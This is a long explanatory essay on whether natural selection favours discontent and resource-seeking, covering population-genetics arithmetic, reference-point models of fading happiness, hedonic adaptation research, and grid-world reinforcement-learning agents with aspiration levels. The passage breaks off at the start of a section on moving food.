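# Does natural selection favour discontent and the pursuit of resources?

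## What the argument says and how selection works

Natural selection changes a population when individuals vary, offspring inherit the variation, and some variants survive or reproduce more than others. Many writers on human nature use it to explain why people seldom stay satisfied for long. They argue that contented individuals stop looking for food, allies and mates while discontented ones continue, so after enough generations almost everyone descends from the discontented. A stronger version of the argument adds that whole populations therefore become greedier and more selfish. The argument belongs to evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the mind. It also uses economics to explain what people gain from effort, demography to describe who has children, and population genetics to model mathematically how inherited types become common or rare.

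In this argument, people are discontented when what they have falls short of some standard, so that they keep striving. This is broader than unhappiness, since it includes a cheerful mountaineer planning the next peak.

### The popular argument

Rafael Euba, in a 2019 essay in The Conversation, wrote that nature discourages contentment because it would lower our guard against threats to survival. By itself, this argument favours watchfulness rather than wealth. Most other versions are about gain. In Discover's *Why Natural Selection Means We'll Never Be Happy*, William von Hippel imagined two Ice Age hunters, Thag and Crag, who each kill a mastodon. Thag stays delighted and lies in the cave reliving the hunt. Crag's joy is gone within a week, so he hunts again, and his later kills bring him a mate and the respect of his clan. Thag has fewer children as a result. In *Homo Deus*, Yuval Noah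 Harari tells the same story about a squirrel whose bliss after eating a nut never fades, while its rivals are hungry again five minutes later.

Robert Wright argued in Time's *Dancing to Evolution's Tune* that pleasure has to fade, because a hunter-gatherer left permanently high by one display of skill would lose standing as "more restless rivals" overtook him. In Tricycle's *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017), Wright added that people also have to overlook that pleasure will fade, or they would chase it with less energy. Arthur C. Brooks's *How to Want Less* (2022), which sets out the most steps, says that "strivers get the goods": a few spare skins and some dried fish get a man through a bad winter and also show possible mates that he is competent.

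Researchers hold versions of this view too. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) links the restlessness to dopamine, a brain chemical whose signals rise when a reward turns out better than predicted. The paper describes the drive for ever-better rewards as beneficial, but says it also leaves people rarely satisfied and feeds overconsumption. *A multilevel selection model for prosocial well-being* (2023) describes happiness as a semi-transient reward for solving problems that mattered to survival and reproduction, and *The pursuit of happiness* (2022) adds that fading reward may aid learning.

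Taken apart, the argument makes four claims:

1. Discontent causes effort.
2. Effort brings resources, such as food, wealth, rank or power.
3. Resources bring descendants.
4. The population therefore becomes more acquisitive, meaning more disposed to gather resources or power beyond its present needs.

The stories are written so that all four are true. Crag, for example, always finds another mastodon, but a real Crag might not. *Optimal ambition in business, politics and life* (2025) models agents who try strategies with random payoffs and keep the first one whose payoff meets their threshold for satisfaction. An agent who is always satisfied keeps the first strategy it tries, while one who is never satisfied draws a new strategy each period. If a strategy's payoff doesn't help predict the payoffs of similar strategies, both agents can expect exactly the average payoff. The best threshold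 is then somewhat above that average, so that the agent rejects poor strategies but stops searching when it finds a good one.

Von Hippel himself cites a study, led by the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, that compared people's self-reported happiness in the mid-1980s with their earnings in the early 2000s. The moderately happy went on to earn the most, and the very happy earned about as little as the unhappy. This also fits the idea that a moderate level of happiness is best, though the study measured earnings rather than number of descendants.

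The claim that resources bring descendants may also no longer be true. Time's *The Evolution of Despair* accepts that striving once slightly raised the chance of passing on genes, but argues that, with contraception, the pursuit of material gain now rarely does. If so, we cannot infer from a motive's origin how it will evolve in future.

Even if each claim in the argument holds on average, the chain as a whole may not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* reports the philosopher Samir Okasha's point that covariance, the tendency of two quantities to rise together, does not pass along a chain. Parents with some trait may have more offspring on average, and offspring may resemble their parents on average, but if the parents with large families are the ones whose children do not resemble them, the trait does not spread. Likewise, if discontent correlates with effort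 at 0.5, and effort correlates with number of descendants at 0.5, the correlation between discontent and descendants can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If discontent affects the number of descendants only through effort and resources, the correlations multiply, so three links of 0.3 each give a correlation of less than 0.03.

### Three conditions

The usual statement of what selection requires comes from *The Units of Selection*, in which the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's scheme to variation among individuals, differences in their survival and reproduction, and a correlation between the fitness of parents and offspring. Fitness is a type's expected contribution to later generations, relative to competing types. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, pointed out that evolution by natural selection does not require fitness itself to be heritable.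 If tall people have more children and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to anyone's fitness from then on.

Natural selection does not occur if any one of its conditions fails, according to a textbook by the biologist Mark Ridley that Godfrey-Smith quotes. If every hunter in the clan is already as restless as Crag, restlessness cannot become more common, however useful it is. If hunters differ in temperament but the restless ones raise no more children than the placid ones, the mix of temperaments stays the same. And if Crag has twice as many children as Thag, but his restlessness came from a hungry childhood and his children grow up no more restless than anyone else's, his extra children do not make restlessness more common.

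The inheritance condition is plausible for a trait close to discontent. *On the beauty of sadness* (2023) cites studies in which genes play a key part in happiness, though low happiness and high striving are different traits. Lewontin specified no mechanism and counted cultural as well as genetic inheritance, so a taste for accumulation that parents teach their children would also meet the condition.

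Counting children is not quite enough, however, because timing also matters. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types of organism that reproduce by splitting in two, one after a day and the other after two days. Every individual leaves two offspring, but the fast type multiplies by 2 each day and the slow type by about 1.41. Similarly, in a growing population, restless people who had the same number of children as others, but earlier, would become a larger share of the population.

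### How fast an advantage spreads

Suppose a population consists of strivers and contented individuals, and that each type breeds true. A striver leaves W₁ offspring on average and a contented individual leaves W₂. One generation multiplies the number of strivers by W₁ and the number of contented individuals by W₂, so it multiplies the ratio between them by W₁/W₂. If that ratio starts at R₀, then after t generations it is

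Rₜ = R₀ × (W₁/W₂)ᵗ

How fast selection shifts the mix of two types depends only on the ratio of their fitnesses. If one type leaves 1.01 offspring and the other leaves 1, the mix shifts exactly as fast as if they left 2.02 and 2, even though the population barely grows in the first case and doubles every generation in the second.

LibreTexts' *One-Locus Models of Selection* solves the formula for time:

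t = ln(Rₜ/R₀) / ln(W₁/W₂)

Suppose strivers start as 1 in 1,000, a ratio of 1 to 999, with a 1% advantage. They make up half the population when the ratio reaches 1, which takes t = ln 999 / ln 1.01 = 6.907 / 0.00995, or about 694 generations. At 25 years per human generation, that is roughly 17,000 years. Most of that time passes while strivers are still rare. They need 473 generations to reach a tenth of the population and only 221 more to reach half. Barton (2016), in lecture notes on the same model, finds this pattern for any small constant advantage.

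The popular argument is therefore right that a small advantage is enough, given time. But if strivers are 1% less fit instead, fewer than one individual in a million is a striver after the same 694 generations. The outcome depends on whether striving raises or lowers fitness overall, and the claim that it raises fitness is only an assumption in the mastodon story.

Strong selection can change a population within weeks. LibreTexts describes a macaque infected with an engineered relative of HIV and treated with an antiviral drug from the twelfth week. A resistant mutant was undetectable in week 13 but made up the whole virus population by week 20. The population was about 150,000, with one generation a day, and 65% of it was resistant by week 16. If a single resistant copy arose just as treatment began, these figures imply that the resistant virus had an advantage of roughly 56% per generation.

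The formula leaves out chance, which can wipe out a useful type while it is rare, and it holds fitness constant. The second simplification matters more for discontent. Fitness is frequency-dependent when it varies with how common a behaviour already is, and Lewontin thought such cases were common, perhaps even the rule. Wright's restless rivals prosper by outdoing contented people, so their advantage may shrink to nothing once nearly everyone is restless. Selection can then maintain a lasting mixture of the two types. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin reasoned similarly about plants with two forms of flower, where neither form replaces the other because having both promotes crossing between plants.

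### Feelings, conduct and consequences

Selection acts on a feeling only through its effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* uses the term "interactor" for the entity on which selection acts directly. An interactor meets its environment as a whole, in a way that causes some replicators, such as genes, to leave more copies than others. In the case of a hunter, the interactor is the whole living body and its conduct. Imagine two hunters who go out equally often and hunt equally well, one driven by a sense of lack and the other by love of hunting. If nothing else differs, they leave the same number of descendants, and selection cannot favour either temperament. The argument must therefore show both that striving increases the number of descendants and that discontent produces striving more reliably, or with less harm to survival and reproduction, than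 enjoyment would.

That is an open question, because bad feelings have other effects. Von Hippel himself holds that the immune system works at full capacity in happy people and slows in unhappy ones, which would make chronic discontent directly harmful. Euba reports the view that depression is useful because it makes people withdraw from ventures they cannot win. On that view, depression reduces effort, whereas the argument depends on discontent increasing it.

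The bolder version of the argument also moves from the feeling of discontent to acquisitive behaviour, then to selfishness, and then to rising resource use by the whole population. Each step needs its own evidence. People can be discontented with their chess or their marriage without accumulating anything. Acquisition can also occur without feeling, as when a plant stores more starch than it needs this season.

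Selfishness, in the evolutionary sense, means raising one's own fitness while lowering that of others, whatever the motive. Lewontin gives an example with no motive at all. In the bread mould *Neurospora*, a defective kind of mitochondrion (the part of a cell that releases energy) takes over the cell, apparently by suppressing the replication of the normal kind. Lewontin also shows that a type can win without being selfish. When two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, neither takes anything from the other, but the strain that divides faster makes up a growing share of the population. When resources run short, selfish behaviour may be an advantage, though selection between groups can limit it.

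The two-type formula describes the make-up of a population but not its size, so it doesn't determine total resource use. Consider a valley that yields 100 units of food a year, all of it eaten, where contented people need one unit each and strivers take two. If strivers replace the contented entirely, the population falls from 100 to 50 and consumption stays at 100. Consumption rises only if the strivers also find new food, which depends on how much more the valley can provide.

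### Minds leave no fossils

The Conversation's *Wired for happiness?* objects that nobody can check these claims about the temperaments of people long dead, because emotions leave no physical traces. Archaeologists can find a hearth, but they can only speculate about what the people around it thought and felt. A plausible account of the role of happiness in survival could be completely wrong, and no test would reveal the mistake. Evolutionary psychologists reply that they assume only the most basic and lasting features of human life: people lived in groups, needed scarce food, water and warmth, and faced rivals and predators. The essay rejects this reply, and it is right to do so in the case of Thag and Crag, because those assumptions are as compatible with Crag freezing to death on a second hunt he did not need as they are with his success.

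The objection goes too far, though, if it is applied to the whole subject. The essay lists fossils, DNA and the observation of living species as the evidence for biological evolution, and only the fossils are missing for minds. Researchers can measure living people's temperaments, incomes and numbers of children, so they can test each step of the argument today. They can also breed short-lived organisms under controlled conditions and observe which behaviour spreads.

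Ancient DNA helps researchers study past selection when a trait has a known genetic basis. LibreTexts describes a gene variant that lets adults digest milk. It is absent from Central European samples more than 5,000 years old, but many European populations now carry it at frequencies of 70% or more. Over those roughly 200 generations, a 1% advantage would have multiplied the ratio of this variant to the other only about sevenfold, so selection must have been much stronger, unless migration also helped spread the variant. Discontent has no single gene to follow, so a similar reconstruction would be much less reliable.

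Models are a limited substitute for historical evidence, but they can show whether a story is coherent and what it depends on. Gao and Edelman (2016), in *Between Pleasure and Contentment*, ran six evolutionary simulations of agents whose happiness depended on what happened to them and influenced what they did next. Agents whose well-being suffered when their neighbours did well had a harder time surviving where food was scarce. Agents whose longer-term happiness rose more after good events than it fell after bad ones generally did better. The mastodon story implies that envy should have been most useful in hard times. In these simulations it did the most harm then, although simulated agents may not behave as our ancestors did.

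## Why rewards fade: the shifting reference point

To explain why pleasure fades, we first have to explain why selection would give an animal wants instead of fixed instructions. In the popular story, Crag, a restless mastodon hunter, goes out again because his pleasure has worn off. But an instinct to hunt every seventh day would get him out of the cave just as well, without any feeling.

### Wants instead of instructions

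*Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) compares natural selection to the owner of a firm and the individual to its manager. The owner can see the firm's profits but not the manager's daily work, so the owner pays the manager by results and leaves the daily decisions to him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. Describing selection as an owner or "designer" is shorthand for the end state of a long period of selection and doesn't imply that evolution plans anything.

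A forager can see which trees bear fruit this week, but this changes too fast for genes to track. Over many generations, selection can build in lessons that no forager could learn in one lifetime, such as the value of a varied diet. A forager with an inherited liking for variety benefits from that lesson and can still choose trees by what it sees.

An animal that wanted only offspring would have too few of them to learn from experience what produces them. Suppose option A yields one child with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, an average of 5/3, while option B reverses the odds and averages 4/3. An individual with no built-in preference tries each option once, commits to whichever produced more, and picks at random after a tie. Robson and Robalino calculate that this individual settles on A only two times in three. It therefore averages 14/9 offspring, or about 1.56, compared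 with 1.67 for a type that has a built-in preference for A. By the two-type formula given earlier, the type that prefers A would grow from one in a thousand to half the population in about 100 generations.

Some direct evidence suggests that brains contain a quantity of this sort. Robson and Robalino describe a 2014 experiment in which Stauffer, Lak and Schultz offered two monkeys gambles over juice and worked out from the monkeys' choices how much each amount was worth to them. The response of dopamine-releasing neurons to unexpected juice rose with the amount along much the same curve as these values.

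### The best use of a limited scale

None of this explains why the feeling should fade. A forager could like fruit as much on the thousandth day as on the first. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, by the economists Rayo and Becker (2005; journal version 2007), derives fading from two limits of the brain.

Their agent, a hunter-gatherer looking for fruit, observes the surroundings and chooses what to do. The choice and some luck together produce an output y. In the example y is fruit, but it stands for anything that helped people reproduce in ancestral conditions, including health, sex and the welfare of kin. Let φ measure how good the choice is, from 0 for the worst available to 1 for the best. Then

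y = E[y | φ] + z

where E[y | φ] is the output to expect from a choice of that quality and z is luck, which averages zero. Once the output arrives, the agent feels an amount of happiness V(y). Before acting, the agent compares the options by the happiness to expect from each.

The first limit is that V has a floor and a ceiling, which Rayo and Becker set at 0 and 1. A brain with finitely many neurons can't produce unlimited joy. *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities* (Robson and Samuelson, 2011) cites experiments in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fire faster as electrical stimulation increases, but only up to a certain level. The second limit is that the agent can't tell which of two options is better if their expected happiness differs by no more than a small threshold ε, so it picks between them at random.

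Either limit alone would be harmless. If perception were perfect, any V that rises with y would rank the options correctly, however narrow its range. If V had no ceiling, it could be steep enough to make even tiny differences in output obvious. With both limits, V cannot be steep everywhere, so the designer has to make it steep where that prevents the most mistakes.

Call φ* the worst choice that the agent still confuses with the best one. Selection favours a V that pushes φ* as close to 1 as possible, and such a V must make the gap in expected happiness between the two choices as wide as it can be. The gap is

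E[V | 1] − E[V | φ*] = ∫ V(y) [f(y | 1) − f(y | φ*)] dy

where f gives the probability density of each output. Wherever the square bracket is positive, the output is more likely to have come from the best choice than from the worse one, and the gap grows if V is as high as possible there. Wherever the bracket is negative, V should be as low as possible. Under the paper's assumptions about luck the two densities cross only once, so the solution is a step: V is 0 for every output below the crossing point and 1 for every output above it.

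The crossing point lies between the average outputs of the worse choice and the best choice. As perception gets finer, φ* tends to 1 and these averages converge, so the step approaches E[y | 1], the expected output of the best choice. This is the agent's reference point, the level of success against which an outcome feels good or bad.

A numerical example shows how a misplaced step lets effort fall unnoticed. Suppose output equals effort plus a standard normal shock, effort runs from 0 to 1, and the agent can't detect differences in expected happiness smaller than 0.01. With the step at 1, full effort gives an even chance of happiness, so expected happiness is 0.5. At an effort of about 0.975 it is 0.49, and the agent notices any further drop in effort. With the step stuck at 3, full effort succeeds only 2.3% of the time, and effort can fall to about 0.77 before the agent notices a difference.

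| Position of the step | Effort can fall unnoticed to about |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.975 |
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.77 |
| 3.5 | 0 |

In the last row, full effort brings happiness only 0.6% of the time. This agent can't distinguish that from never, so idleness feels as good as work. A scale that rises gradually also does worse than the well-placed step. If happiness rose evenly from 0 at an output of −3 to 1 at an output of 5, the agent couldn't distinguish full effort from any effort down to 0.92.

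These figures support only half of the popular argument. Thag becomes careless because his standard is too easy to meet. But a hunter whose standard is two units too high can do almost nothing to change his chance of meeting it, so he becomes even more careless than one whose standard is two units too low. In this model, selection favours a standard that a person doing his best meets about half the time, so it works against insatiable types as well as placid ones.

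"Effort" is also a loose name for φ, which measures the quality of a choice. If sleep is the best choice for someone with a sprained ankle, then sleeping has φ = 1. The model explains why people respond keenly to differences between options, without implying that they should always be busy.

The all-or-nothing feeling comes from the simplifying assumption that extreme happiness puts no strain on the body. Rayo and Becker also solve a version in which every departure from a neutral mood does. If the strain rises steeply enough, the best V is a smooth S-shaped curve, steepest at the reference point. Stauffer and his colleagues also found S-shaped curves in their monkeys.

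### How the standard moves

So far the reference point stands still, because the agent's prospects do. Fading comes in when prospects change. Suppose that luck persists, so that this period's conditions are last period's conditions plus a new shock. A forager who has moved into a rich valley is likely to be in a rich valley tomorrow as well. If the agent chooses well in both periods, output follows

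yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + zₜ

and the best forecast of today's output is simply yesterday's. Since the step belongs at expected output, the reference point is yₜ₋₁. The agent is happy when today beats yesterday and unhappy when it doesn't. A forager who brings home 10, 14 and then 13 baskets of fruit is pleased with the 14 and disappointed with the 13, although 13 would have delighted him two days before.

Rayo and Becker derive this habituation without assuming that pleasure wears out. If the standard had stayed at 10 while the valley grew richer, nearly every choice would have exceeded it, and good choices would have felt no better than mediocre ones. The standard also falls after a loss, for the same reason. A forager driven out of the valley soon finds four baskets satisfying, which he wouldn't if he always wanted more than he had ever had.

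When conditions persist only partly from one period to the next, the reference point becomes a weighted average of past outputs and a fixed level. People habituate slowly when conditions change slowly. If luck in one period doesn't help predict luck in the next, the weights on the past are zero and the reference point doesn't shift. A gambler at a fair wheel should therefore enjoy the fiftieth win as much as the first. This is a strong prediction because it ties how a pleasure fades to how well the past predicts the future.

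The same reasoning implies that people should compare themselves with others. In the model, each person's output is the sum of the quality of their choice, a shock shared by everyone in the area, and a private shock. In a drought everyone's harvest falls, so a low harvest is weak evidence that a farmer chose badly. Comparing it with the neighbours' average removes the effect of the drought, which makes that average the best reference point. People in this model care about their neighbours' success because it is informative, even where outranking them brings no food or mates. They should therefore compare themselves most with those who face the same conditions.

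If private luck persists and shared luck varies, the two rules combine:

reference point = own last output + peers' output now − peers' last output

A man and his neighbours each earn 10 every year, until one year the neighbours' income rises to 15 and stays there. His reference point that year is 10 + 15 − 10 = 15, so he is unhappy even though his own income hasn't changed. The next year it is 10 + 15 − 15 = 10, and he has got used to being poorer than they are. Rayo and Becker regard this as the distinctive result of their model. A neighbour who has always been richer should bother people less than one who has just overtaken them.

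Taking it easy today lowers the standard an agent faces tomorrow. According to Rayo and Becker, this is worthwhile only if the weights that the standard puts on past outputs, each discounted for how far off its effect is, add up to more than 1. If the standard is just the last period's output, the only weight is 1, so an agent with any impatience loses more happiness today than it gains from the lower standard later. Slacking off also doesn't help if the standard depends on what the agent could have achieved instead of what it did achieve.

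### Happy half the time

If the agent always chooses well, output differs from the reference point only by the new shock, so happiness depends entirely on luck. When good and bad shocks are equally likely, the agent is happy half the time in both rich and poor periods, and a run of successes doesn't raise that share.

The model implies that satisfaction with any particular success won't last, but it leaves open whether people feel good or bad on average between successes. The floor of 0 and the ceiling of 1 are arbitrary labels. If the floor felt like mild contentment and the ceiling like bliss, the agent would make the same choices, because only the gap between them guides behaviour. Some popular writers are therefore wrong to conclude from this kind of reasoning that natural selection condemns people to unhappiness. Surveys, discussed in a later section, suggest that the average feeling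 is mostly pleasant.

The best support for the model's central claim comes from changes in mood over minutes. *Subjective functions* (2025) cites a 2014 gambling experiment by Rutledge and colleagues in which people's moment-to-moment reports of their well-being closely followed their recent prediction errors, the differences between what they won and what they had reason to expect. The model predicts this if the reference point is an expectation.

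Over months and years, the evidence is more mixed. Hedonic adaptation is psychologists' term for the fading of pleasure or pain after a lasting change. Frederick and Loewenstein (1999), in *Hedonic adaptation*, reviewed research on noise, imprisonment, bereavement, disability, food, erotic images, wealth and cosmetic surgery. According to *Reflections on changeability versus stability of health-related quality of life*, Brickman and Campbell introduced the image of a "hedonic treadmill" in 1971 and compared the process to smell, where a perfume is strong at first and soon hardly noticeable. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that social scientists have taken this comparison with the senses too far.

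In the most famous finding, reported in 1978, Brickman and colleagues found that lottery winners were no happier in general than other people and took less pleasure in everyday events. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment that gave better housing to extremely poor families in Latin America. The families' satisfaction rose substantially, but 60% of the gain had gone after eight months on average, according to a summary quoted in Wei's *Hedonic adaptation*. That is fast for something as useful as a sound house. The families still kept 40% of the gain, whereas an agent whose standard is simply last period's output would have kept none.

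Other lasting changes, including unemployment and marriage, produce long-term shifts in well-being, according to research reviewed in *Social comparison and segregation reveal well-being traps*. In *Accounting for Adaptation in the Economics of Happiness*, Kimball, Nunn and Silverman (2015) used a large survey of older Americans to track many kinds of event, and found that the events' effects on well-being followed very different courses over time. Part of this variety fits the theory. Rayo and Becker note that people get fully used to a permanent change only if the weights on past outputs add up to 1. A standard tuned to luck that usually fades would have smaller weights, so people would adapt only partly.

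*Deconstructing the hedonic treadmill* (2008) analysed German, British and Swiss household surveys and found, in most of its statistical models, that people who were happier in one year tended to be happier in the next. This is harder to reconcile with the reference-point model, because if happiness came only from new luck, last year's happiness would not predict this year's. But the surveys ask people about their lives, while the reference-point model concerns the feeling after a single outcome. A person may well stay generally cheerful from year to year even though the pleasure of each success fades.

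### A standard that trails behind

Rayo and Becker derive where the reference point should be but don't show how a brain could move it there. Robson, Whitehead and Robalino (2022) supply a mechanism in *Adaptive Cardinal Utility*. Economists use "utility" to mean the inner value that guides a choice. In the paper's model, an agent sees two options whose true values lie between 0 and 1, but perceives only which of several intervals each value falls into. It chooses correctly if the values fall into different intervals and guesses if they fall into the same one.

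With N dividing lines between the intervals, the agent makes the fewest mistakes when every interval is equally likely to contain an outcome. Its chance of error is then 1/(2(N + 1)), which is 25% with one line and 5% with nine. A simple rule can move the lines to these positions. Whenever an outcome lands between two lines, both move one small step towards it. Intervals that contain many outcomes shrink and the others widen, so the agent comes to see fine differences in the range where most of its choices lie.

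Robson and colleagues simulated nine lines over 100,000 periods. For the first 20,000, all outcomes from 0 to 1 were equally likely. Then they permanently shifted the odds heavily towards the top of the range. With the lines still in their old places, the agent would get nearly 14% of its choices wrong, and its average utility would jump from 0.5 to about 0.87. As the lines moved up, the error rate returned to 5% and average utility to 0.5, so the agent felt no better than at the start, even though its outcomes were better. An outcome of 0.5, which used to be middling, now gave almost the lowest possible utility.

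Larger steps make adaptation faster but leave the lines jittering around their best positions, so the best step size depends on how often conditions change. Robson and colleagues suggest that this is why people take years to get used to a new town but only minutes to get used to the stakes in a card game.

They also consider measuring success by the fitness lost through mistakes, which is a better measure than the number of mistakes. Under a modified rule suited to that measure, average utility may return only part of the way to its earlier level after an improvement, or overshoot it. This version can account for the families who kept 40% of their gain, but a model that allows partial, complete and excessive adaptation is also difficult to refute.

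The mechanical version differs most clearly from Rayo and Becker's in how it treats steady growth. Their reference point is the best available forecast, so it would include any growth the agent could foresee, and the agent would still be happy half the time. In the mechanical version, the lines react only to what has already happened. While rewards keep rising, the lines trail behind them and average utility stays above 0.5, and while rewards keep falling, it stays below 0.5. People should therefore prefer rising rewards to falling ones, sometimes even when the falling series gives them more.

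Vestergaard and Schultz (2015), in *Choice mechanisms for past, temporally extended outcomes*, observed this preference in a gambling task. They call it a "banker's fallacy", a fixation on immediate growth even when accepting a temporary decline would earn more. The preference may also affect wages. Robson and Robalino cite a 1993 study by Frank and Hutchens of intercity bus drivers and airline pilots, whose pay rises with years of service. Bus drivers have little room to improve and many pilots arrive already trained by the military, so their pay may rise simply because workers like it to.

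This result comes closer than any other in the literature to a taste for more and more. Someone with such a mind can stay more satisfied than average, but only by continuing to gain. To link this feeling to people's choices, however, Robson and Robalino also assume that people correctly foresee how their own standards will move. In Robson's model with Larry Samuelson, good decisions depend on people not foreseeing this.

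### Wanting and having

Psychologists distinguish decision utility, the value that guides a choice, from experienced utility, the satisfaction people feel once they have what they chose. In a 1998 study, Schkade and Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, although the Michigan students expected Californians to be much happier. They called this overestimate a "focusing illusion" and treated it as an error, but Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could have favoured it.

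In the model, a first choice and some luck produce a result, part of that result carries over, and a second choice and more luck add to it. Suppose the best choice is worth 1 in each period and half of the first result carries over. At the start, the expected total is 1 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the step that guides the first choice belongs at 2.5. If luck in the first period is +1, its result is 2. The expected total becomes 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, and the step moves to 4 so that it can guide the second choice. If luck in the second period is then −0.2, the total comes to 3.8. That would have been a success by the standard of 2.5 that applied before the move to California, but it now counts as a failure because it is below 4.

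Once the standard has moved, happiness depends only on luck in the second period, so the probability of being happy is one half whatever the first choice was. An agent who foresaw this would have no reason to prefer California to Michigan, or a good plan to a bad one. The agent must therefore make the first choice using a standard that ignores the later adjustment. This is a precise version of Robert Wright's popular claim that people must overlook the fading of pleasure to pursue it with energy.

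Robson and Samuelson predict that people will overestimate both how good a success will feel and how bad a setback will feel. Ambition alone would not explain the second error. They also disagree with Schkade and Kahneman about the remedy, since in their model people who corrected the illusion would make decisions that were worse for their fitness. Someone who cares more about a pleasant life than about how many descendants they have may still have good reason to doubt that moving to California would make them as happy as they expect.

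The preference for rising rewards still conflicts with the idea that people ignore how their standards will shift, since such people would have no obvious reason to choose a rising wage for the satisfaction it will bring. Perhaps people learn to anticipate the shift in familiar sequences such as wages but not in rare decisions such as moving across a continent, though neither model covers both cases.

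### Feelings that should not fade

A burn keeps hurting even when the sufferer expects it to. In *On the causes and consequences of hedonic adaptation*, Perez-Truglia (2012) objects that the earlier evolutionary explanations can't account for this, because a single happiness scale with a moving reference point should adapt to everything. He proposes that feelings have different functions. Some guide behaviour over the long term and can safely adapt. Others, such as pain, warn of damage and trigger a defence, and these should not adapt at all, because an animal that got used to its broken leg would walk on it.

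*Asymmetric Hedonic Contrast* reports eight studies with 4,999 participants, in which comparison with a reference point affected people's feelings about bad outcomes more strongly than their feelings about good ones, apparently because they pay more attention to reference points when things go badly. This is evidence against a general claim that bad feelings last and good ones fade. It is compatible with Perez-Truglia's proposal, since losing money in an experiment is not an injury, provided that the proposal distinguishes alarms from guides rather than pain from pleasure. If the proposal is right, hunger and cold may keep people striving without a shifting reference point, which is needed only for the striving that continues after they are fed and warm.

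### When disappointment brings rest

All the models so far begin from a limit on what the brain can feel or perceive, but other assumptions can also produce the same behaviour. *The pursuit of happiness* shows that comparisons with the past can help an agent learn even without such limits, and a later section describes its simulated learners. The University of Bristol's *Why animals compare the present with the past* describes a 2013 model by the biologists McNamara, Fawcett and Houston, in which the behaviour arises from uncertainty about the environment.

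In their model, an animal doesn't know how conditions will change, but it can use the past as a clue. If food suddenly becomes scarce after a long period of plenty, the shortage is probably temporary, so the animal does best to save its energy until the good times return. An animal that has known only scarcity has no reason to expect better times and must keep working. In the same shortage, the animal used to plenty should therefore work less hard than the one used to scarcity. When conditions suddenly improve, the animal used to scarcity should again work harder.

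Rats behaved this way in laboratory experiments in the 1940s. Those that had learned to expect a large amount of food at the end of a passage ran more slowly towards a small amount than rats that had only ever received the small amount. Robson and colleagues note that, in experiments Crespi published in 1942, rats trained on small rewards also ran faster towards large ones than rats that had received large ones all along. Researchers have since reported such contrast effects in starlings, bees and newborn babies.

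A shifting utility scale can also explain the rats' behaviour, since the same pellet is worth less to an animal with a high standard. The two explanations predict different results in an environment where past conditions carry no information about future ones. An animal there would have no reason to wait, so McNamara's effect would disappear, but a scale that automatically follows recent rewards would still produce a contrast.

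The rats' behaviour is hard to reconcile with the claim that discontent causes effort. The discontented rats, which receive less than they are used to, slow down, while the rats that speed up have just received more than they expected. By the same logic, a hunter used to mastodons might hunt less after a bad month, while his neighbour from a poorer valley went out every morning.

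## Artificial learners that aim above what they have

Simulated learners are better than rats for testing whether dissatisfaction increases effort, because a researcher can build two that differ only in how easily they are satisfied.

These simulations use reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. At each step the agent is in some state, such as a square on a grid, where it takes an action and receives a number as its reward. For every action in every state, it keeps an estimate, Q, of the total reward that will follow, with later rewards counting slightly less. After each step, it adjusts the estimate for the action it just took slightly to reflect the result. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random in case another action is better.

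### Two kinds of reward

The reward an agent learns from can differ from what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, distinguished the two and asked which reward would lead an agent to the greatest fitness. The designer, standing in for evolution, wants the agent to collect the objective reward. The agent itself learns from a subjective reward, which therefore corresponds to its feelings. A designer who cares only about food might still do best by building an agent that also enjoys new places.

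In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan built a subjective reward f from three parts:

f = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

Here r is the objective reward for the step, and the weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. The first part is the objective reward itself. The second compares it with the agent's own estimate, so a reward counts for less once the agent has come to expect it. The third compares it with an aspiration level ρ, a target that the designer sets and that can lie above anything the agent has yet obtained. The agent then learns by the rule

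Q ← Q + α(f + γQ′ − Q)

where Q′ is the highest estimate in the next state, α is the learning rate, and γ = 0.99 discounts the future.

### Looking for food on a grid

The agent lives on a 7 × 7 grid with internal walls. It can move in four directions or stay put, and one time in ten it does something other than what it chose. One square in the top right holds food, worth +1 for each step the agent spends there. Two squares hold poison, worth −1, and two are sinkholes, which are very hard to leave. Every square without food or poison gives 0. The agent starts in the bottom left, about 12 steps from the food by the best route.

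Dubey and colleagues tried 1,330 combinations of weights, together with a range of aspiration levels, learning rates and rates of random action. They averaged each agent's objective reward over 100 versions of the grid and reported the best agent of each type. The standard agent uses only the first part of the formula.

| World | Length of life (steps) | Standard | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
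|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stays put and the agent can stay on it | 2,500 | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent restarts at a random square after each meal | 12,500 | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food moves every 1,250 steps | 5,000 | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

In the first world, the comparison-only agent collected 84% of the reward it would have collected by standing on the food all its life, and the standard agent collected 53%. In the second world, where the agent had to keep finding its way back, comparison doubled the total reward.

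An example with four squares in a row shows why. The agent starts on square 1, the food is on square 4, and all estimates start at 0. The agent's aspiration level is 0.95. Its first action brings no food, so its subjective reward is 0 − 0.95 = −0.95, and with a learning rate of 0.1 the estimate for that action drops to −0.095. Untried actions still have estimates of 0, so the agent prefers them. It soon moves to square 2, where its subjective reward is also negative, and goes on to square 3. On square 4 it receives its first positive subjective reward, 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and stays there.

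The standard agent receives 0 on each of the first three squares. Its estimates don't change, so it doesn't favour new squares over ones it has already visited, and it moves at random. If moving into the end wall leaves it where it was, it needs 18 steps on average to reach the food for the first time, although the food is three steps away.

### When the food moves

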